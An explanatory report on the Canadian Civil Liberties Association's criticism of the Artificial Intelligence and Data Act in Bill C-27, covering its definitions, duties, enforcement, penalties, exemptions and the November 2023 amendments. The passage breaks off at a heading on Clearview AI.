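# The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's criticism of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Bill C-27)

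## What the Act would have required, and what the CCLA said about it

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was the Canadian government's first attempt at a general law on artificial intelligence. François-Philippe Champagne, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, tabled it on 16 June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which Parliament never passed. The Act would have required companies that build or run AI systems to look for harm and discrimination the systems might cause and to reduce the risk. Its main duties applied to "high-impact" systems.

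The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA), an independent national organisation founded in 1964, works on privacy, equality, criminal justice and constitutional freedoms through advocacy, research and litigation. It wanted a law on AI, but argued that the Act put commercial interests ahead of rights, left central terms for the government to define later, gave enforcement to the ministry that promotes the AI industry, and exempted the government itself.

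### Bill C-27 and its three parts

Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, contained three new statutes. Part 1, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), would have replaced the privacy rules for businesses in a federal law adopted in 2000. Part 2 would have created a tribunal to hear appeals from decisions of the independent federal Privacy Commissioner and to impose penalties under the CPPA. Part 3 was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA).

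Charland, Savoie and van den Berg explained in the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (2022) that the privacy parts reused the content of Bill C-11, which Champagne's ministry had introduced in November 2020 and which died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021. AIDA had no such predecessor. In its *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, the Government of Canada presented AIDA as a first step towards a new regulatory system that would steer AI innovation in a positive direction.

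Debate at second reading, when members vote on a bill's principle, began in November 2022. According to the Parliament of Canada's official record of the bill, *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*, the House of Commons approved it on 24 April 2023 in two recorded votes, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, and referred it to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (the Industry committee). The committee first met on the bill that September and still had it when the session ended on 6 January 2025.

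The law firm Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023) reported that Champagne gave the committee the full text of a set of amendments to AIDA on 28 November 2023. The CCLA had written its main submission eleven weeks earlier, so its objections concern the June 2022 text.

### Which companies and which systems

Under the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022), AIDA's rules applied to a company if it carried out a "regulated activity" in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce. Regulated activities included designing, developing or making available an AI system, or managing its operations. A company could also come under the rules solely by processing data about human activities, or supplying such data to others, for the purpose of designing, developing or using an AI system.

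The Act defined an AI system as technology that works at least partly on its own, processes data related to human activities by machine learning "or another technique", and produces content, decisions, recommendations or predictions. The law firm AHBL called this definition broad.

The Act would have covered an Ontario firm that designed software to rank job applicants and sold it to employers in Alberta, because the firm would have made an AI system available across a provincial border. It might not have covered a firm that did business only within its own province. *The Dawn of AI Law*, a commentary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, described this limit as intentional, since it left room for provinces to pass their own AI laws. The Act would also have excluded federal government institutions, and products and services under the control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence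 agencies.

Most of AIDA's duties fell on the person "responsible" for a system, meaning anyone who designed it, developed it, made it available or managed its operation in the course of that trade. More than one company could be responsible for the same system. In the example, the Ontario firm would be responsible for the ranking software, and a large employer that ran it across several provinces might be too. The bill did little to divide the duties between them. In a letter to the committee, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) later listed obligations along the chain from developer to operator as one of five areas for amendment.

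Section 7 required whoever was responsible for an AI system to assess whether it was a high-impact system. The bill defined that term only as a system that meets the criteria "established in regulations", meaning rules that the cabinet would write after Parliament passed the Act. No such rules existed in June 2022, so the Ontario firm could have read the whole bill without learning whether its software was high-impact.

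Under the Act, a company would have had to assess whether its AI system was high-impact and keep a record of its reasons. If it used anonymized data, it would also have had to establish measures for how the data was anonymized and managed. Only companies with high-impact systems would have had to mitigate risks, publish a description of the system and report harm to the minister.

### Duties for a high-impact system

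Under section 8, the company responsible for a high-impact system would have had to establish measures "to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output". The bill defined harm as physical or psychological injury to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. It defined biased output as content, or a decision, recommendation or prediction, that adversely differentiates "directly or indirectly and without justification" on a ground of discrimination that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, or on a combination of such grounds. The definition excluded output whose purpose and effect are to reduce a group's disadvantage, so a tool built to widen access for an under-represented group would not have counted as biased for that reason.

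Section 9 added monitoring. The company had to check that people were following its mitigation measures and that the measures worked.

The record-keeping rule in section 10 was wider because it covered every regulated activity. Companies would have had to describe "in general terms" the measures they had set up and the reasons for their section 7 assessment. A firm that decided its system was not high-impact would therefore have had to explain why in writing, and the minister could have demanded to see the explanation.

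Section 11 would have required companies to publish a plain-language description of each high-impact system on a public website. The description had to cover the system's use, the kinds of content it generates or decisions it makes, and the mitigation measures in place. Companies that supplied a system had to describe its intended use, and companies that operated one had to describe its actual use. A job-seeker could in principle have compared the two descriptions of the applicant-ranking software.

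Finally, section 12 required the responsible company to notify the minister "as soon as feasible" if use of the system resulted, or was likely to result, in material harm. The bill defined neither "material harm" nor "serious harm", a phrase in its statement of purposes. Charland and colleagues pointed out that regulations would define "material harm". Section 12 also did not mention biased output, although section 8 treated it, like harm, as a risk to mitigate. On a plain reading, a company that discovered discriminatory results had to report them only if they also caused injury, damage or loss.

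The bill qualified nearly all of these duties with the phrase "in accordance with the regulations". It set the order of the steps, but the cabinet or the minister would have decided how thorough each step had to be.

### Ministerial orders

The minister would have enforced these duties through orders, under sections 13 to 21. By default this was the Minister of Industry, who could delegate the work to an AI and Data Commissioner inside the ministry. The powers grew stronger as the grounds for concern grew:

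- The minister could demand a company's general records at any time, with no suspicion of wrongdoing (section 13).
- Further records about a high-impact system required reasonable grounds to believe that its use could result in harm or biased output (section 14).
- If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken sections 6 to 12, or had ignored a demand for records, the minister could order an audit. The company could be told to audit itself or to hire an independent auditor, and it paid in either case (section 15).
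- After an audit, the minister could order the company to carry out any measure that addressed a point in the audit report (section 16).
- The minister could order a company to stop using a high-impact system, or to stop making it available, if its use created "a serious risk of imminent harm" (section 17).
- The minister could also order a company to publish information about its compliance, but not confidential business information (section 18).

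Section 30, which listed the offences under this part of the Act, did not include disobeying an order as such. The minister could instead file the order in the Federal Court, which gave it the force of an order of that court.

### Penalties and offences

AIDA provided for both prosecution and administrative penalties, which officials could have imposed without a criminal trial. Regulations, not the bill itself, would have set the penalty amounts, classified violations as minor, serious or very serious, and established the procedure. Until those regulations existed, only a criminal court could have imposed a fine. The stated purpose of the administrative penalties was to promote compliance "and not to punish", and the government would have had to choose between a penalty and a prosecution for any one act.

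The Act had two groups of offences. Section 30 made it an offence to break any of the duties in sections 6 to 12, or to obstruct or mislead the minister or an auditor. A company could avoid conviction by showing due diligence. An employee's act was enough to prove the offence unless the company showed that it had neither known of the act nor consented to it.

Sections 38 and 39 covered more serious conduct and applied to any AI system, high-impact or not. One offence was to possess or use personal information to build or run an AI system while knowing or believing that the information came from a crime. Another was to make a system available without lawful excuse, knowing that, or being reckless as to whether, it was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or substantial damage to property, if the harm or damage then occurred. A third was to make a system available with intent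 to defraud the public and cause someone substantial economic loss, if the loss then occurred. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022), the government's review of the bill against the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, states that only these offences could lead to prison.

The maximum sentences, with fines in Canadian dollars, would have depended on whether the Crown proceeded by indictment, the procedure for serious cases, or by the simpler summary procedure.

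| Offence and offender | On indictment | On summary conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of sections 6 to 12, obstruction or false information: company | $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater | $5 million or 2%, whichever is greater |
| The same: individual | Fine at the court's discretion | $50,000 |
| Offences in sections 38 and 39: company | $25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater | $20 million or 4%, whichever is greater |
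| The same: individual | Fine at the court's discretion, prison for up to five years less a day, or both | $100,000, prison for up to two years less a day, or both |

Revenue meant gross worldwide revenue in the financial year before sentencing. For a company with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum fine on indictment was $60 million for neglecting its duties under sections 6 to 12 and $100 million for an offence under section 38 or 39. Those are large fines for a regulatory statute, and they would have enforced duties whose details had not yet been published.

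### The CCLA's submission of September 2023

The CCLA put its full case to the Industry committee in *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology regarding Bill C-27*, dated 12 September 2023, two weeks before the committee's first meeting on the bill. It was written by Daniel Konikoff, interim director of the association's privacy, technology and surveillance programme; Tashi Alford-Duguid, a staff lawyer; and Noa Mendelsohn Aviv, the executive director and general counsel. Of its 23 recommendations, the first nine mainly concern the CPPA, the tenth concerns the tribunal, and numbers 11 to 23 concern AIDA. The CCLA held that Parliament should heavily amend AIDA if it was not going to scrap it.

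They grouped their criticism of AIDA under harm, regulation and gaps. The objections on harm were these:

- The Act's purposes did not recognise privacy as a fundamental human right.
- The definition of harm left out injuries to privacy, dignity and autonomy.
- It covered individuals but not groups, and it did not treat biased output as a harm in itself.
- The words "without justification" implied that an AI system's discrimination against someone could sometimes be acceptable.

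Konikoff and colleagues objected that the Act itself did not define high-impact systems, and they proposed risk tiers modelled on the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal. They also wanted Parliament to delete section 36(a), which would have allowed regulations to define what counted as a justification for biased output.

The CCLA objected that the minister would issue the orders in sections 13 to 21 with no independent regulator involved. It also objected that companies would judge for themselves whether their systems were high-impact, and asked for an outside assessor. It wanted transparency duties for all AI systems, which could include explaining how a system reached its decisions and disclosing information about its training data and accuracy. It opposed the exclusion of public bodies, in particular those responsible for national security and public safety. In its last recommendation,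 number 23, it called for annual reporting and periodic review by Parliament, because the technology was likely to keep developing faster than legislators could respond.

The submission also reproduced a petition that the CCLA had launched in July 2023 and more than 6,500 people had signed. Some of the petition's demands went further than the 23 recommendations. The signatories wanted extra funding for the Privacy Commissioner and a moratorium on facial recognition in Canadian industries until a robust regulatory framework was in place.

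## Undefined high-impact systems, narrow harms and missing rights

AIDA's main duties applied only to high-impact systems, a term the bill left the cabinet to define. A company that classified its system as not high-impact therefore had almost no duties to the public under the Act.

### The CCLA's four complaints

The CCLA objected first to leaving the criteria to regulations. Konikoff and colleagues argued that a government can change regulations without a vote in Parliament, and that legislators and civil society have little chance to scrutinise them. The bill also did not indicate what principle the criteria would follow. A system might count as high-impact because it could do the most harm, because it affected the most people, or because the most businesses used it. Elizabeth May, a Green Party MP, made a similar point in March 2023, according to the parliamentary record at openparliament.ca.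 She asked, "When will we know what the bill means?" and said the definition was circular, since a high-impact system was one that met the criteria for a high-impact system.

The second complaint was that companies would decide for themselves whether their systems were high-impact. A firm that classified its system as not high-impact would have avoided the most demanding duties, which gave it a reason to do so. The minister could have discovered a wrong classification by demanding the firm's records, but only if someone already suspected that the system existed and was high-impact.

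Thirdly, the CCLA wanted the public to know about systems not classed as high-impact as well. Konikoff and colleagues called the duty to publish a description of each high-impact system "a good start". They argued that people should also be told when an AI system uses their personal information, and should be able to opt out of its use in decisions about them. Their examples were a patient whose data a hospital feeds into a diagnostic system and an artist whose work a company uses to generate images. They pointed out that people cannot complain about a system if they do not know anyone is using it.

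Finally, the CCLA argued that members of Parliament could not usefully amend the Act because most of what they would want to amend did not exist yet. Konikoff and colleagues wrote that AIDA amounted to "an expression of intent to make a law", referring to its lack of a definition of high-impact systems and of details about the mitigation and monitoring measures.

### Risk tiers borrowed from Europe

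For a remedy the CCLA turned to the European Union's proposed AI Act. The submission described four tiers:

- **Unacceptable risk:** banned. The examples were real-time remote biometric identification (recognising people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features), social scoring, and systems that manipulate people's behaviour.
- **High risk:** allowed if the system meets set requirements and passes a conformity assessment, a check against those requirements before anyone uses it.
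- **Limited risk:** allowed if the company is open about it, for instance by telling people that they are dealing with an AI system or looking at a deepfake.
- **Minimal or no risk:** allowed without restrictions.

Under Recommendation 15, Parliament would have written similar tiers into AIDA and defined high-impact systems by their potential for "material and immaterial" harm. The largest change would have been at the top of the scale, because AIDA made some conduct an offence but did not ban any type of AI system outright.

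Two other recommendations went beyond the European model as the CCLA described it. One of them, Recommendation 19, sought transparency duties for all AI systems, whereas the EU imposed none on its lowest tier. Requiring a company to explain its system's decisions is reasonable for software that ranks job applicants but hard to justify for a spam filter.

Recommendation 18 would have had an independent assessor, instead of the company, decide whether a system was high-impact. This would have removed the conflict of interest, but every AI system in interprovincial trade would have needed an outside assessment, even those to which most of the Act did not apply. The submission did not discuss who would accredit or pay the assessors. A less burdensome rule would have let companies classify their own systems and had a regulator check the doubtful cases. The government later moved some way towards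 that.

### Flexibility, factors and a list

The government's first defence was that AI changes too fast for fixed definitions. Champagne's office said in May 2023 that the bill offered a flexible framework whose standards and regulations could evolve with the technology. Konikoff and colleagues answered that having no rules is not the same as being agile. Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, compared the bill's agility to the arc of a body falling off a cliff, according to *Canada mustn't rush into legislating AI*, CBA National's report on a Canadian Bar Association symposium.

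In its companion document of March 2023, the Government of Canada listed factors it would weigh in setting the criteria for high-impact systems, including the risk to health, safety and human rights, the severity of possible harm, the scale of use, and how far people could opt out. These factors had no legal force and left unclear how to classify a system that scored high on one and low on another.

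A proper definition arrived with the amendments of 28 November 2023. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could "reasonably be concluded" to fall within a class listed in a schedule to the Act. The seven classes covered the use of AI:

1. in employment decisions, including recruitment, pay, promotion and dismissal;
2. in deciding whether to provide services to an individual, of what type, at what cost or in what order of priority;
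3. to process biometric information in order to identify people, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind, with an exception for confirming someone's identity with their consent;
4. to moderate or rank content on online platforms, including search engines and social media;
5. in health care and emergency services, except for medical devices that other rules already covered;
6. by courts and administrative bodies in decisions about a party to a case;
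7. to help police and other peace officers do their work.

The Ontario firm's applicant-ranking software would have counted as high-impact under class 1. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), the ministry that drafted AIDA, explained the choice of classes in a guide attached to the minister's letter. It described the first two classes as a way to put existing protections against discrimination into practice, and said that obligations would scale with risk, so a low-risk use within a class would need little mitigation.

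The list largely met the complaint about the missing definition. It also weakened the government's earlier defence, because Parliament could have had both a definition and flexibility in June 2022. The cabinet could still have added, changed or deleted classes by regulation, and the ministry cited the Hazardous Products Act as a precedent for such a schedule. The CCLA's worry about later governments remained, since a cabinet could have deleted the biometric class without a vote. It would first have had to consider the effects on society, on individuals' health and safety, and on their rights under international treaties, and whether other laws already regulated the use adequately. Fasken questioned how that last factor would work, because the government admitted that other laws already covered the initial seven classes to some degree.

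The amendments had mixed effects on self-classification. The AI and Data Commissioner could have demanded a company's assessment of its system, and would then have had to say in writing whether they agreed with it and why. But the amendments replaced the original sections 6 to 12 and dropped the general duties to assess a system and record the reasons. A company that thought its system fell outside the list would no longer have had to write anything down until the Commissioner asked. No independent assessor would have been involved in that decision.

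The revised transparency rules would have required anyone operating an AI system, high-impact or not, to tell people it was AI if they might otherwise mistake it for a human. This was the only new duty to the public that covered every AI system. It would have applied to a convincing customer-service chatbot but not to software that silently rejects a loan application. Developers of general-purpose systems, such as those behind chatbots and image generators, would have had to make their best efforts to ensure that people could identify the output as AI-generated.

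For high-impact systems, however, only the operator would still have had to publish a description. The supplier would have given the operator a manual instead, so a job-seeker could no longer have compared the ranking software's intended use with its actual use. Neither version of the Act would have entitled the job-seeker to an explanation of a rejection. Ontario has since required notice without relying on a high-impact label. Employers there have had to disclose their use of AI in screening job applicants since 1 January 2026, according to HR Law Canada's *Human rights law already covers AI-assisted HR decisions* (2026).

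Parliament would have had much more of the law to judge after November 2023. The amended text listed the steps a supplier had to take before selling a high-impact system, including assessing its adverse impacts, testing the mitigation measures and adding features that allow human oversight. Regulations would still have set the standard for most of those steps.

### Harm to individuals and harm to groups

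AIDA defined harm as injury, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. The CCLA wanted to add harm to privacy, dignity and autonomy (recommendation 12), and harm to groups (recommendation 13).

Konikoff and colleagues drew on the law professor Margot Kaminski, who argues that risk-based laws tend to undervalue whatever is hard to measure. Unlike a lost wage, the loss a person suffers when a shop secretly photographs their face has no figure attached to it, and under AIDA it would not have counted unless it led to psychological harm or a financial loss.

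Part of the argument for recognizing group harm is that small individual losses can add up. If a pricing system charges people in one neighbourhood fifty cents more per purchase, the neighbourhood loses a great deal even though no customer loses enough to complain. Chapdelaine (2024), in *Algorithmic Price Personalization and the Limits of Anti-Discrimination Law*, finds a similar difficulty in existing human rights law. A claimant must show a more than trivial disadvantage, and small price differences may fall short unless tribunals can consider their cumulative effect. Some effects have no individual victim, as when a ranking system makes one community's speech harder to find.

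The government accepted much of this reasoning when it chose its classes of high-impact systems. Its guide said that bias in content moderation could affect fairness and autonomy across society even if it had no immediate effect on an individual's health or livelihood, and that biometric systems carried "significant privacy risks". Yet the definitions of harm and biased output did not change, as *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) shows by setting the old and new wording together. A supplier would have had to assess "adverse impacts", a phrase broad enough to include a loss of privacy, but would have had to mitigate only the risks of harm or biased output. Suppliers would therefore have had no duty to reduce some of the dangers that led the government to list their systems as high-impact.

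Recommendation 13 also asked Parliament to treat biased output as a harm in itself. In the original bill, the duty to notify the minister and the power to stop a system both depended on harm, not bias. If bias had counted as harm, a company that found its software rejecting qualified women might have had to report it without first working out what each applicant had lost. The November version still did not require companies to report bias alone, because its reporting duty applied to "serious harm".

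Scassa (2024), in *A Reasonable Apprehension of AI Bias*, found a different limit in AIDA's definition of bias, which covered only the grounds in human rights law, such as race, sex and disability. A system that treated rural residents unfairly would not have produced "biased output", because where a person lives is not usually a protected ground. The CCLA's amendments would not have changed this unless rural residents counted as a group that had suffered harm.

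### Privacy in the preamble

The preamble to Bill C-27 called the protection of privacy interests essential to autonomy, dignity and the enjoyment of fundamental rights, and listed the right to privacy among Canadian values. AIDA itself mentioned privacy only in the names of other laws and offices. Its stated purposes were to regulate trade in AI systems and prohibit conduct that might cause serious harm. The law firm BLG (2022) described the Act as "principles-based, as opposed to a rights-based framework" and noted that it created no new individual rights.

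Recommendation 11 would have added privacy, as a fundamental human right, to AIDA's purposes. The change would not by itself have let anyone sue, but it could have influenced how courts interpreted the rest of the Act, because courts read a statute's duties in light of its purposes.

Champagne offered to recognise privacy as a fundamental right in the body of the bill, but only in the CPPA. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023) for 2 November records two other witnesses welcoming the promise. At the same hearing, Konikoff asked for the right to be recognised in both the CPPA and AIDA, arguing that privacy matters at every stage of the data life cycle. The amendments to AIDA that followed later that month did not change its purposes.

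The government had a fair case for its division of labour. The CPPA would have governed how companies collect and use personal information, including information they feed into AI systems, and duplicate rules in AIDA might have caused confusion. The CCLA's own examples partly support this view. Clearview AI collected three billion facial images from social networks, and the property company Cadillac Fairview photographed five million shoppers to analyse their age and gender, both without consent. Investigators dealt with both cases under existing privacy laws.

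But they did so after the companies had taken the pictures. AIDA's duties were meant to apply earlier, while a company was designing a system or deciding how to run it, so the CCLA had reason to want privacy among the risks to consider at that stage. The CCLA also saw the CPPA as a weak substitute because it allowed companies to use some data without consent, including where they had a "legitimate interest" that outweighed the effect on the individual.

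### Bias "without justification"

The CCLA objected most categorically to the words "without justification" in the definition of biased output. Konikoff and colleagues called it "anti-rights" to suggest that bias against a member of an equity-seeking group could ever be justified. They recommended deleting both the phrase (recommendation 14) and section 36(a), which would have let the cabinet define justification (recommendation 16).

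Canadian law allows some distinctions of this kind. Section 15 of the *Canadian Human Rights Act* (1985) permits an employer to exclude someone because of a "bona fide occupational requirement", a genuine need of the job, and permits a service provider to treat people differently if there is a "bona fide justification". The Library of Parliament gives the example of a job that requires a certain level of fitness. Software that screened out applicants who could not meet such a requirement might disadvantage people with disabilities and still be lawful. The CCLA's claim that nothing can justify such a distinction misdescribes this law, which AIDA's wording followed closely.

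The permission is narrow, however. Chapdelaine sets out the test that the Supreme Court of Canada adopted in 1999. The employer or business must prove that it adopted a standard for a purpose rationally connected to the job or service, that it honestly believed the standard was necessary, and that the standard is in fact reasonably necessary. To prove the last point, it must show that accommodating the people affected would cause undue hardship, which the Canadian Human Rights Act measures by health, safety and cost.

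Chapdelaine argues that a wish for higher profits would not pass this test on its own. A statistical pattern is not enough either. In a 1992 case, the Supreme Court allowed an insurer to charge young single men more for car insurance, but only because the majority accepted that the insurer had no practical alternative. The majority warned that allowing discrimination whenever statistics supported it would perpetuate stereotypes. The warning matters for AI because machine learning works by finding statistical patterns.

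AIDA contained none of these safeguards. It did not refer to section 15, mention undue hardship or assign the burden of proof. Section 36(a) would have let the cabinet define what counted as justification, and the CCLA feared that companies would hide bias behind "pre-approved" justifications. The Canadian Human Rights Act also allows regulations on undue hardship, but the government must publish a draft and the Canadian Human Rights Commission must hold public consultations on it.

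The objection to section 36(a) therefore holds, but the case for deleting "without justification" is weaker. Deletion would have required companies to reduce the effect of a distinction that human rights law permits. It would not have banned the fitness requirement, because AIDA only required companies to mitigate the risk of biased output. Parliament could have met the CCLA's stronger concern by defining justification through section 15 and removing the cabinet's power to define it otherwise, but the November amendments made neither change.

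### A grocery store's coupons

The Right2YourFace Coalition, which includes the CCLA, asked in its *Joint letter on Bill C-27's impact on oversight of facial recognition technology* whether a grocery store's system for handing out coupons would be high-impact, and whether using facial recognition would change the answer. Suppose a chain with stores in several provinces buys a system that recognises returning shoppers on camera and offers each of them a discount on a screen.

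Under the bill as tabled, the chain and its supplier would each have had to classify the system against criteria that did not exist. Some of the companion document's factors suggested that it was high-impact, since millions of people might pass the cameras and could hardly opt out of buying food. The small loss from a missed discount suggested that it was not. If the companies decided that the system was not high-impact, they would have had to keep their reasons on file but would not have had to tell shoppers anything. A high-impact classification would have required them to address discriminatory offers and financial losses, but not the scanning of faces itself.

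The November amendments would have put this system in class 3 because it uses biometric information to identify people. That largely met the coalition's demand that the bill itself name facial recognition and similar technologies. The supplier would have had to test its safeguards before the sale, and the chain would have had to arrange human oversight, collect feedback from users and describe the system on a website. The chain would not have had to post a sign at the door telling customers that the system was AI, because they would not mistake a coupon screen for a person.

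Small design changes could have altered the result. If shoppers had agreed to confirm their identity by showing their faces at a kiosk, the consent exception might have applied. If the cameras had only estimated age and gender, as Cadillac Fairview's did, they would have identified nobody, and the system might have fallen outside class 3. Chapdelaine thinks personalised pricing would probably have belonged in class 2, which covered the cost of services to an individual. A personal discount is a form of personalised pricing, but groceries are goods and class 2 mentioned only services.

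Under the CCLA's proposals, an outside assessor would have classified the store's system and might have had to reject it. The submission listed real-time remote biometric identification among the uses that the EU would prohibit, and this includes a camera that recognises shoppers as they walk in. The EU's final Act, adopted in 2024, limited this ban to use by law enforcement, so a Canadian law that followed the final version would have treated the store's system as high-risk. Shoppers would then have received notice and a way to opt out, and the companies would have had to count the loss of privacy as a harm even if every customer got the same discount.

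## Enforcement by the industry ministry and the exemption for government

Better definitions of harm and risk would have protected people only if they were enforced. AIDA left enforcement to the minister who heads Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a ministry that also promotes the AI industry.

### The minister's control of enforcement

Konikoff and colleagues pointed out that ISED, which drafted the Act, would also have drafted its regulations. The cabinet would have made the most important ones, but the minister alone could have made those on record-keeping, the timing of public descriptions, and reports of material harm. Section 31 would have let the cabinet put a different minister in charge, but the government planned to run enforcement from ISED.

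An older applicant who suspected that the Ontario firm's ranking software marked people down for their age would have had no complaints procedure to use under AIDA. The applicant could only have written to the ministry and hoped that the letter gave the minister reasonable grounds to order an audit. The firm or an auditor it hired would then have done the audit, subject to qualifications set by regulation. The Dais and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, two university policy centres, criticised this arrangement in their *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023), citing research that audits are poor when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. The minister would have received the audit report and decided whether to order changes and whether to tell the public about any violation.

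Cabinet would also have decided by regulation who could impose administrative penalties and how a company could appeal them, and it could have let the minister choose the officials involved. Only fines for offences would have required a court.

Bill C-27 would have left enforcement of its AI rules to a minister, but the government was willing to let an independent officer enforce the bill's privacy rules against businesses. Under the CPPA, the Privacy Commissioner, who answers to Parliament, could have investigated a company and ordered it to comply.

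### A Commissioner inside the ministry

AIDA provided for an AI and Data Commissioner, but the position was less independent than its title suggested. Under section 33, the minister "may designate a senior official" of the ministry as Commissioner, to assist with administration and enforcement. The Commissioner would have had only the powers the minister chose to delegate, which could have included any power except making regulations. The minister could also have delegated nothing or left the post empty. The section set no term of office and gave no protection against removal.

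In its submission, the CCLA called oversight without an independent regulator "a blurred line between parliamentary action and executive decision-making". The attached petition raised the question of whether the minister would put the private sector's interests or the public's first.

The sharpest criticism of the Commissioner came from other groups. Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a coalition of 45 organisations, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 2 November 2023 that the Commissioner would have "no independence" to enforce the Act. At a round table held in October by the Dais and McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, participants called the lack of independence "the most glaring travesty" of AIDA. Konikoff attended, but the organisers did not attribute the phrase to anyone.

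ISED argued that AI changes quickly, so the people who make policy and the people who administer it need to work closely together. This argument has some merit, because officials who inspect companies learn which rules do not work. Canada also already lets a ministry regulate some AI, since Health Canada assesses medical devices before they go on sale. But Health Canada's main concern is health, while ISED would have been judging companies whose growth it was supposed to encourage. The Act never came into force, so nobody can show that ISED would have been lenient with them. The objection is that ISED would have had an incentive to be lenient, even if its officials acted in good faith.

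### Who else could have enforced the Act

Recommendation 17 was that Parliament either create an independent regulator for the ministerial orders in sections 13 to 21 or have the minister share oversight of those orders with the Privacy Commissioner. The petition went further and asked for all oversight of compliance to move to the Privacy Commissioner.

Sharing enforcement with the Privacy Commissioner would have been quicker than building a new office, and some participants at the October round table favoured using the Commissioner's existing staff and expertise. But AIDA also dealt with physical injury, property damage and discrimination, which privacy regulators do not usually handle. The submission did not explain who would have prevailed if the minister and the Commissioner disagreed about an order. Recommendation 17 also did not mention section 29, so on its own it would have left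 the penalty scheme to the cabinet.

The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group's *Brief on Bill C-27* (2023) proposed the most detailed alternative, which was to make the AI and Data Commissioner an officer of Parliament. The cabinet would have had to consult opposition leaders in both houses before appointing the Commissioner, and both houses would have had to approve the appointment. The Commissioner would have hired their own staff and reported to Parliament every year. The brief also proposed replacing "Minister" with "AI and Data Commissioner" in the relevant sections.

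The Dais and the McGill centre also preferred a parliamentary appointment, like the Auditor General's, but would have accepted a cabinet appointment, like the Competition Commissioner's. A cabinet appointment follows an open selection process and would have given the Commissioner more distance from ISED, though the responsible minister would still have recommended the candidate. The two centres saw no need to take rule-making away from the government. Under either model, ministers would have kept control of policy through legislation and regulations, while someone else decided individual cases.

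They also wanted individuals and groups to have the right to complain to the Commissioner. For the job applicant, this might have mattered as much as how the Commissioner was appointed, because even an independent regulator cannot act on a problem it has not heard about.

The Monitoring Group warned that the committee might not be allowed to add an independent oversight body, because doing so could exceed its power to amend a bill. This was one of the group's reasons for preferring a new bill.

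### What changed in November 2023

In the guide to its amendments, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada acknowledged the complaints that the minister had too many powers and a conflict of interest. It moved the investigative powers to the Commissioner and left most of the others with the minister.

| Power | Bill as tabled | November 2023 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents from a company | Minister | Commissioner |
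| Order an audit | Minister | Commissioner, who could also carry it out |
| Order an audited company to fix a violation | Minister | Minister |
| Stop a system that poses an imminent danger | Minister | Minister |
| Order a company to publish compliance information | Minister | Minister |
| Design the penalty scheme | Cabinet | Cabinet |

The new powers would have let the Commissioner enter business premises, copy data and test an AI system, so an audit would no longer have depended on the company or an auditor it paid. The Commissioner could also have audited a company that was only likely to break the rules. If the minister asked for an audit without reasonable grounds, the Commissioner would have had to refuse and give written reasons.

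That last rule protected companies from an overzealous minister, but the amendments did less to address the critics' fear of a lenient one. If an audit had confirmed that the ranking software discriminated by age, only the minister could have ordered the firm to fix it, and nothing required the minister to act. The Commissioner's best response would have been to pass the findings to another regulator, such as the Canadian Human Rights Commission, and the amendments made this easier. The Commissioner would also have had to publish an annual report, which could have brought some public pressure.

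The Commissioner would still have been an ISED official. If the minister designated no one as Commissioner, the Commissioner's powers would have gone back to the minister, as Austin and colleagues show in their side-by-side text. The minister could therefore have controlled investigations by leaving the post vacant.

After the amendments, the digital rights group OpenMedia wrote its *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*, which listed the lack of an independent Commissioner among the concerns of the Assembly of First Nations. The government has since proposed a separate commission to enforce its new privacy law for businesses, according to the AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36*.

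### What section 3 excluded

Even an independent Commissioner would have had no authority over the government's own AI. Section 3 contained two exclusions that worked in different ways.

Section 3(1) of AIDA excluded every federal "government institution" as the Privacy Act defines it. The term covers departments and a long list of agencies. The immigration department, for example, could have used an AI system to sort visa applications without any duty under AIDA. A private company that sold the system to the department would still have had duties under the act.

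Section 3(2) excluded products, services and activities "under the direction or control" of the defence minister, the director of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) or the chief of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), the signals intelligence agency. Because this exclusion applied to the product, it could also have covered the private contractor that made it. A company that built a surveillance tool to CSIS's specifications might never have had to assess it for bias. Off-the-shelf software that CSIS bought would probably still have been subject to the Act, since CSIS would not have controlled its design.

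The cabinet could also have extended section 3(2) by regulation to the head of any other federal or provincial department or agency. The wording did not limit this power to national security, so the cabinet could have exempted software controlled by a provincial health ministry, for example.

Konikoff and colleagues wrote that AIDA did not apply "to Canadian law enforcement", which is broader than the bill's text. Section 3 excluded federal institutions under the Privacy Act, which include the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, but not provincial or city police. Provincial and city forces would still have escaped AIDA's main duties, because those duties applied only to international or interprovincial trade, and police do not investigate crime as a trade. The general offences in sections 38 and 39 had no such limit, so in principle they could have applied to a city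 force but not to the RCMP.

The CCLA was therefore close to right in practice about police as users of AI, but wrong about the companies that supply them. ISED's guide stated that AIDA would apply to high-impact systems sold across borders to police, courts or health authorities.

### Clearview AI and the line between public and private

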